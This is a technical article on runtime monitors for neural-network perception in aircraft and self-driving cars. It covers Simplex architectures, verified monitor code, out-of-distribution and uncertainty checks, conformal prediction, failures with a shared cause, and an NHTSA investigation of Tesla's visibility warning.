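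This result matters for setting requirements because testing a network by itself can make an error look serious when the rest of the system corrects it, or harmless when the system amplifies it. Testing the whole system is slower. Each simulated run along the runway took about three minutes, so He and Schumann fitted a statistical model to the results and used it to choose the next tests, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour.

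They would use the same results in operation. If the active network no longer meets its requirements, the monitor checks whether the other network suits the current conditions and, if so, switches to it. The assured fallback takes over only if neither network is suitable. The switch can phase one source out gradually to avoid a jolt, and its rules prevent it from switching back and forth.

A second network keeps the aircraft moving, but it cannot replace the recovery function. Two networks with similar training may fail in the same glare. Trying the second network also takes time. In the taxiing example, another half second at a 6-degree heading error adds about half a metre to the margin, so the monitor has to start the switch earlier.

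### Making the monitor trustworthy

The safety argument now depends on the monitor, and an error in its code could be as dangerous as an error in the network. One way to reduce that risk is to write the monitor as a short specification and generate the code from it automatically.

He and Schumann write their rules in temporal logic, which can express conditions over time, such as "the cross-track error has not exceeded 2 metres for more than three seconds". NASA also uses Copilot, a language in which every quantity is a stream, a sequence with one value per time step. A taxiing monitor in Copilot would have streams for speed, heading and distance from the edge. It would calculate the margin from speed and heading, and fire a trigger whenever the distance fell below the margin.

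Copilot translates the specification into C, a language common in onboard software. It accepts only calculations that need a limited number of past values, so the C program uses a fixed amount of memory. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, present a tool that checks each translation. The tool proves three things:

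- The specification and the C program start with matching values.
- If their values match at one time step, they also match at the next.
- At every step, both fire the same triggers with the same data.

Together, these form a bisimulation, a proof that the two behave identically for input sequences of any length. For a thermostat that averages its last five temperature readings, the tool had to prove 5 small statements about the starting values and 44 about a single step. Thirty of the 44 only confirmed that the program never reads or writes outside its stored list of temperatures.

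The checks exposed errors in Copilot, including unsafe memory use and incorrect C code. In one case, given an input of zero, the function that returns a number's sign gave 0 in the specification but 1 in the C program. In a taxiing monitor, that could make an aircraft moving exactly parallel to the edge appear to be drifting to one side. The developers have fixed the errors.

Scott and colleagues also checked a monitor that detects when an uncrewed aircraft is too close to another, and the tool proved the monitor's one substantial statement in less than a second. At NASA's Langley Research Center, drones flew with monitors that warned of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The team used the proof of the code as evidence for those monitors, but relied on randomised tests and measurements to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time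 or memory.

The proof assumes that the compiler correctly turns the C program into machine instructions. The tool checks a version compiled with little optimisation, although the version used in flight may be optimised more. For decimal arithmetic, the tool by default proves only that both programs apply the same operations in the same order, without calculating the results.

More importantly, the proof does not show that the specification is right. Suppose an engineer writes the taxiing formula correctly but supplies the heading in degrees to a sine function that expects radians. The function would treat 6 degrees as 6 radians, giving a margin of minus 8.4 metres. The C program would still match the specification, but the monitor would never trip while the aircraft was on the pavement.

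Engineers therefore need a separate argument for the specification. They can derive the specification from a proved model of the whole system, as ModelPlex does. Pasareanu (2024), in *Formal Verification and Run-time Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, replaces the network with a simpler probabilistic or worst-case description of its possible outputs. She then calculates which outputs would keep the system safe and uses the result as the monitor's rule. This rule would catch the mix-up between degrees and radians, but it would still depend on a correct model of the aircraft and its surroundings.

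### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

A monitor that has little information about its surroundings must be conservative. Perception Simplex, an earlier design by members of the Synergistic Simplex team, uses lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to detect obstacles that a self-driving car's neural network misses. Its detector is conventional software that provably detects any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. From this guarantee, the designers calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

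The detector has no lane information, so the car may brake to a halt for something harmless in the next lane. The network has this information, but safety engineers normally keep unverified information out of a monitor. Synergistic Simplex allows the monitor to use a learned output only if that output and the function being monitored are independent, meaning that neither feeds into the other.

Lane detection meets this test when the monitored function is obstacle detection. The monitor can then brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, ease off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignore anything farther away. An output that feeds into obstacle detection fails the test, because a single fault could then cause errors in both the network and its monitor.

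Bansal and colleagues tested the design in a driving simulator. They made the network miss a stationary obstacle by replaying its commands from an empty road. They did ten runs for each combination.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | Collided in every run | Completed 10 of 10 runs |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions; stopped in every run | Completed 1 of 10 runs |
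| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions; stopped in every run | Completed 7 of 10 runs |

The increase from 1 to 7 completed runs shows a gain in usefulness but not in safety, because no system hit the obstacle in the neighbouring lane. The size of the gain is uncertain because each system had only ten runs. The monitor also slowed the car, which took about 15 seconds to finish the route, compared with 10.5 seconds for the network alone.

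The monitor can also send information to the route planner instead of immediately overriding it. When the monitor reported the missed obstacle in a separate simulator, the planner found a safe way past in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when it began changing lanes before the car reached the point where the monitor had to brake.

The guarantee covers only failures of obstacle detection. It assumes that obstacles do not move towards the car, that the sensors work, and that lane detection is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend the last assumption by arguing that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, like a car with faulty brakes.

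That argument does not cover the case in which both functions fail. Suppose a lane-detection fault has a 20% chance of causing an accident directly and a 50% chance of misleading the monitor, and a missed obstacle has a 50% chance of causing an accident if nothing catches it. Under the formulas of Bansal and colleagues, the chance of an accident with both faults present is 60% for the network alone, 20% for Perception Simplex and 40% for Synergistic Simplex. The percentages are invented, but their order follows from the proof by Bansal and colleagues. Using the lane information when both faults are present therefore loses some of the simpler monitor's protection.

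The independence condition rules out only a direct flow of information from one function to the other. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, so low sun or a dirty camera could still affect both at once. An engineer who wanted to rely on this design would therefore need to measure how often the two fail together, as well as how often each fails.

### Does the monitor replace assurance of the component?

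Advocates of runtime assurance often present the monitor as a substitute for assuring the complex function. Peterson and colleagues examined this claim by planning the development of an automatic landing function for an imaginary five-seat electric aircraft twice, once in the usual way and once with a monitor.

The usual approach required 880 software assurance activities and the monitored approach required 848, a reduction of less than 4%. At a higher level of confidence, the figures were 1,024 and 983. Both also required the same 110 aircraft- and system-level activities. The reduction is small because the monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need full assurance, and the complex function still needs some.

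The developer saves more work on later updates. If the complex function is improved but the monitor is unchanged, only the complex function needs new evidence, at its lower assurance level. Peterson and colleagues estimate that this could cut the work for an update by up to a factor of seven. That would help the developer of a neural network, who may want to retrain it often. But they count activities, not hours, and warn that defining the monitor's boundaries will take substantial effort.

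The component's own failure rate still matters unless the monitor and recovery function are perfect. If a network needs them to intervene once every 100 hours, and they fail to handle one in 10,000 of those cases, the system fails once every million hours. That is ten times the rate usually allowed for a Hazardous failure. To meet the limit, the developer must either make the monitor and recovery function fail one-tenth as often or improve the network until it needs them only once every 1,000 hours.

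Improving the network may be the easier option, because a developer can measure how often it needs a rescue. About 3,000 representative hours without a rescue would show, with 95% confidence, that the network needs fewer than one rescue per 1,000 hours. Demonstrating directly that the network meets the Hazardous limit would take about 30 million hours. A monitor can therefore reduce the evidence needed for the network from an impossible amount to a practical one, which is a stronger argument for runtime assurance than the number of activities saved.

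The calculation holds only if the monitor is as reliable when the network fails as at other times. If one network failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the monitor, the system fails at least once in 100,000 hours, even with the improved network. The analysis of shared causes therefore matters more than the average reliability of each part.

A monitor also protects only against the hazards it checks for. The taxiing monitor keeps the aircraft on the pavement, but it would not stop the network from steering into a fuel truck parked on the centreline. The developer must either add a monitor for that hazard or provide direct evidence that the network avoids it.

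Cofer asks whether engineers can make the monitor and backup easier to verify than the network. They can for the edge of a runway, because the monitor needs only a map and a position. To catch a fuel truck that the network missed, the monitor has to detect the truck itself. Lidar can do that within a provable range, but if only a camera can detect the hazard, the monitor may need to interpret the same images as the network.

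## Monitoring learned perception

A collision monitor checks the measured distance to a known danger, such as another aircraft, the ground or the edge of a runway. A monitor for a vision network has to detect errors without such a measurement. For example, when the network marks a runway in a camera image, the monitor has no true runway position to compare the mark with.

Engineers therefore look for signs that tend to accompany errors. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications on the subject. They describe changes in the incoming data as a common stand-in for accuracy, because the correct answers are often unavailable during operation. For perception, there are four main methods:

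| Method | Input | Score | Threshold | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check on operating conditions | Position, attitude, time of day, weather | Whether each value is within its limits | The stated limits | The network makes an error in permitted conditions |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | The image, or the network's internal values | Distance from the training data | An extreme percentile of the training data | Rejects images the network handles well and accepts familiar ones it gets wrong |
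| Uncertainty estimate | The network's output | Predicted size of the error | The largest error the aircraft can tolerate | The estimate is small but the output is badly wrong |
| Consistency check | Several outputs, other sensors or successive images | Disagreement with geometry or physics | An accepted rate of false alarms | Errors that agree with each other |

### Checking the operating conditions

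The operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which a system should work. For a camera-based landing system, it might require daylight, clear weather and an aircraft within a certain range of approach paths. The monitor compares readings from GPS and other sensors with those limits. It uses simple rules, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software.

He and Schumann also use the time of day and the fuzziness of the image, which a short conventional program can measure. One of their rules switches to another network only after the image has been too fuzzy for 10 seconds. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second covers 100 metres in that time, so a different check has to catch sudden errors.

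These checks cannot detect an error the network makes in permitted conditions, or a condition that no sensor measures.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Networks usually perform best on images similar to their training data. A monitor can measure simple properties of each image, such as brightness, and reject any image with a more extreme value than 99% of the training images. It can also reject an image that produces an unusual pattern of values inside the network.

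A network may still classify an unfamiliar image correctly. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened a set of test photographs and found that a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejected all the brightened photographs would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

A network can also misclassify a familiar image. Training adjusts the network to do well across many images, so the network may learn features that separate most of them but fail on the rest. One of the networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images in its training set.

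Guérin and colleagues then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by giving it the correct labels. They tested it with two network designs and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the images showed types of object the network had never learned, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It did worse on altered images and deliberate attacks.

The result would probably be much worse in service, where unfamiliar images are rarer. Suppose a network gets 6% of familiar images wrong and every unfamiliar one wrong. If half the images are unfamiliar, a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches 94% of the errors. If only one in 100 is unfamiliar, it catches 14%, because most errors occur on familiar images.

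Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test a monitor on whether it rejects wrong answers, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same definition. The definition also affects how engineers build the monitor. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified images from the data that defined "normal" for one monitor, the share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no increase in needless rejections.

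### Estimating uncertainty

Most object detectors give each detection a confidence score, but the score can be too high or too low. A network can instead learn to predict the size of its own error. In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a network to locate the four corners of a runway and predict a standard deviation for each coordinate. Training penalised large errors with small standard deviations, and standard deviations that were larger than necessary.

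On 1,261 images held back from training, the mean error was 0.8 pixels and the typical predicted standard deviation was about 1 pixel. A monitor could reject any image for which the predicted error is too large for a safe landing. However, these predictions are reliable only in conditions similar to the training data. In unfamiliar conditions, the network may predict a small standard deviation even when its estimate of a corner's position is far from the true position.

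#### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to calculate a safety margin that holds with a chosen probability. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol et al., 2025) applies it to the box that a network draws around a runway. The box must contain the whole runway because the next stage looks for the runway's corners only inside it.

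Engineers first run the trained network on a calibration set of images with known answers that they did not use for training. For each side of the predicted box, they record how far it would have to move outwards to reach the edge of the runway. They then choose a margin large enough to cover most of those errors, and the system adds it to every new box.

With 999 calibration images and a permitted failure rate of 10%, each of the four sides may fail 2.5% of the time. The margin for a side is then the 975th smallest of its 999 recorded errors. A new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 2.5%. For all four sides together, with α as the permitted failure rate,

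$$P(\text{runway inside the expanded box}) \ge 1-\alpha = 90\%$$

The guarantee holds for any network, however its errors are distributed. It requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

The 90% is an average over all images, so failures could be concentrated in one kind of approach, such as landings into a low sun. It also applies only when the network has found the runway, since a margin cannot correct a missing box. Lowering the allowed failure rate to one in 10,000 would require at least 39,999 independent calibration images.

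#### When conditions shift

A change in weather, camera or airport can make new images differ from the calibration set, and the guarantee then no longer applies. Suppose engineers calibrate the margin in clear weather, and haze later affects 20% of approaches. If the expanded box contains the runway in only 60% of hazy images, the overall figure falls from 90% to 84%, which understates the risk to an aircraft landing in haze.

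*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method that keeps a coverage guarantee if the distribution shift stays within an assumed limit. One simple measure of shift is the largest change in any event's probability. If that change is at most 5 percentage points, coverage calibrated at 90% stays at or above 85%. Calibrating for 95% would restore 90% coverage but widen the margins. Engineers still have to choose the limit in advance, and the guarantee fails without warning if the real shift is larger.

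### Checking the output against known geometry

Valentin and colleagues added a consistency check because the network's uncertainty estimates could be wrong in unfamiliar conditions. They adapted it from a method that GPS receivers use to detect faulty satellite signals.

The runway's true dimensions are known, and its four corners give eight image coordinates. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, so two independent pieces of information remain for checking. The computer finds the position and orientation that best fit the detected corners, then calculates where the corners should appear from there. It divides the difference between each detected and calculated coordinate by the predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up, with a correction for the fitting.

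If the predicted uncertainties are right, the total exceeds a value *s* with probability $e^{-s/2}$. A threshold of 9.2 therefore rejects 1% of good images. At 30 images per second, this would cause a false alarm about every three seconds if the errors were independent. Raising the threshold to 18.4 would reduce this to about one every five and a half minutes, but would let larger errors pass.

The threshold also depends on how accurate the uncertainty estimates are. Valentin and colleagues found that their network's standard deviations might need to be about 20% larger. If so, the uncorrected total would be 44% too high, and a threshold meant to reject 1% of good images would reject about 4%.

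In a test of the check, the predictions were altered so that the far end of the runway appeared 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fitted both the correct and the altered corners, and the totals were clearly separate from those for unaltered predictions. The test used only one type of error, and a large one, so smaller errors may be harder to detect.

The check fails when the errors are consistent with each other. If the network marked all four corners of an identical parallel runway, the computer would find a position that fitted them perfectly. A GPS position accurate enough to distinguish the runways could expose that mistake.

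A monitor can also use successive measurements to detect perception failures. *TRIM* (2026) presents a monitor for road vehicles that tracks a lidar-based detector's internal activity over time, because failures often develop gradually as something blocks the view or a sensor deteriorates. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, this monitor identified missed objects better than an otherwise matched monitor that used one scan at a time.

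### Three monitors on a landing system

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of monitor on the single task of finding the runway in a landing image. They used LARD, a public collection of runway images, and a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. They discarded the 36% of the 12,212 training images that were outside the intended range of approach paths. They then trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

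The researchers built three monitors:

- The operating-conditions monitor checked that the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended range. It could not check the weather, which the data did not record.
- The image-statistics monitor measured brightness, saturation, edges and the variety of pixel values, and rejected images with extreme values.
- The internal-values monitor recorded values from just before the network's output during correct detections, and rejected detections whose values fell outside the recorded ranges.

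Dario and colleagues counted an output as wrong if the network missed the runway, added a false one or drew a box whose overlap with the true box was less than 70% of their combined area. *Safety gain* is the share of all images on which the monitor rejects a wrong output. *Residual hazard* is the share on which it accepts a wrong output, and *availability cost* is the share on which it rejects a correct one. The last column below, calculated from these results, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

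| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and statistics | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Conditions and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
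| Statistics and internal values | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors gave the lowest residual hazard, about half the original, but most of that reduction came from rejecting more images rather than from identifying the ones with errors. The monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, which removed errors on 9.7% of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have removed errors on 8.2%.

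The internal-values monitor was the most selective, removing almost twice as many errors as random rejection would have. Combining it with the operating-conditions monitor gave about the same error rate among accepted images as using all three monitors, and rejected far fewer correct outputs. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too high for safety-critical use.

The image-statistics monitor was more useful in a second experiment, when the researchers added blur, fog, noise or extra brightness to the images. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images. The image-statistics monitor rejected all of these errors, while the internal-values monitor rejected only a small fraction, leaving a residual hazard of 76.9%. The operating-conditions monitor could not have helped, because the recorded position and attitude had not changed.

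The image-statistics monitor also had a weakness with moderate frosted-glass blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor caught errors on only 6.0%. Designers would depend on this monitor if they expected noisy cameras, but would have little reason to include it if they expected only normal images. The right combination of monitors therefore depends on how often each condition occurs in service, which cannot be measured from a test set with equal numbers of each condition.

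### Tesla's check for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras alone to detect the road ahead, and the driver must be ready to take over. The software includes a check that should warn the driver when glare, fog or dust degrades the cameras' view. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes an investigation of this check after nine crashes, one of them fatal.

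In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records contained further crashes in similar conditions, in each of which the software also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis suggested that a later update to the visibility check might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA treated these results as grounds for a fuller investigation, not as proof of a defect. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that the investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles.

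The investigation was still open in July, when NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, alert the driver and disengage. Those times matter as much as whether the check works. At 70 mph, a car reaches a stationary vehicle 150 metres ahead in 4.8 seconds. Braking at 0.8 *g* takes 62 metres, so the software and the driver together have 2.8 seconds before braking must start, which leaves the software 1.3 seconds if the driver needs 1.5.

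A failure rate cannot be calculated from these crashes, partly because they exclude drives on which the warning worked. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The further crashes fit a pattern in which the same glare or dust causes both vehicle detection and the visibility check to fail, although the agency has not established the cause.

### When one cause defeats both

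Suppose a landing network fails once in 1,000 approaches and its monitor misses 5% of those failures. If the misses are independent of the cause of the failure, one approach in 20,000 has an undetected failure. Now suppose that in 20% of network failures, the cause also disables the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and 5% of the rest:

$$0.001 \times (0.20 \times 1 + 0.80 \times 0.05) = 0.00024$$

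With the shared cause, 2.4 failures in 10,000 approaches go undetected, nearly five times as many as if the network and monitor failed independently. Two in 10,000 would remain even if the monitor caught every failure that did not come from the shared cause. A shared cause behind just over 5% of network failures would double the independent rate.

This error is easy to make because the 5% normally comes from a test set. If the test set leaves out glare, and glare causes both the network and the monitor to fail, the true figure in service will be far higher than the measured 5%.

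To find shared causes, engineers can list everything the network and monitor both depend on, then introduce a fault in each item and record how both respond:

| Shared item | Possible fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Dirt, glare or electronic noise | Add the fault to recorded images |
| Training data | A type of runway missing from both data sets | Keep some types of runway out of training and use them for testing |
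| Image labels | People marked the wrong edge of the runway | Have other people label a sample again |
| Runway map | Wrong width or position | Change the map |
| Computer or clock | The monitor checks an old image | Delay or drop some of the data |

He and Schumann simulated dirt on a camera lens and found that the effect depended on where the dirt was and which network was used. One network performed very well overall but failed when the dirt was in certain places. Another performed less well overall but was less sensitive to dirt. Two networks using the same dirty lens can therefore fail in different cases, but only testing them together will show how much their failures overlap.

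Results from Dario and colleagues show why each fault needs its own test. The internal-values monitor missed 80% of the network's errors on normal images, 94% with the strongest noise, and 66% with the strongest brightness change. Noise therefore seems to weaken both the network and this monitor, while extra brightness makes the network's errors easier to detect.

Waiting for enough failures in service would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that shared causes account for less than 1% of network failures, engineers would need to observe about 300 failures, none of them from a shared cause. If the network fails once in 1,000 approaches, that would take about 300,000 approaches. Engineers can get an answer much sooner by introducing faults deliberately, but they still need service records to estimate how often each fault occurs.

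A designer can also reduce what the monitor shares with the model it checks. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) presents a monitor that detects when an object detector has missed a person. The monitor uses a separate, general-purpose vision model, so it can flag some failures even when the detector's internal values look normal. But both models process the same image, so this does not help if the camera has failed. Using a different type of sensor for the monitor would give more protection.

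### Scoring a monitor

Detection accuracy alone can make a useless monitor look good. If a network is wrong on one image in 1,000, a monitor that never rejects anything is 99.9% accurate.

A monitor can also be good at detecting noisy images but poor at telling which ones the network will get wrong. With the mildest noise that Dario and colleagues tested, the image-statistics monitor rejected 99.8% of the images, which made it an almost perfect noise detector. But the network had handled 68% of those images correctly, so the monitor discarded nearly all the correct outputs along with all the errors.

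Engineers therefore need to report the hazards prevented, the hazards that remain and the service lost. Comparing the result with random rejection of the same number of images, as above, shows how much of the benefit comes from which images the monitor rejects.

Scores should also cover whole approaches, because an error on one image may do no harm while a few seconds of consistent errors could cause an accident. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) propose a monitor that estimates the risk of breaking a safety rule, such as a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway. It calculates this from a series of noisy observations and a model learned from simulations. Where the model's probabilities are uncertain, the monitor uses the highest risk consistent with them.

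In the shared-failure example, the monitor catches 7.6 network failures in every 10,000 approaches. If it also rejects 1% of good approaches, crews will abandon about 100 landings unnecessarily in the same 10,000 approaches, or about 13 for each failure caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the failures would have led to an accident, and on the risk of abandoning a landing.
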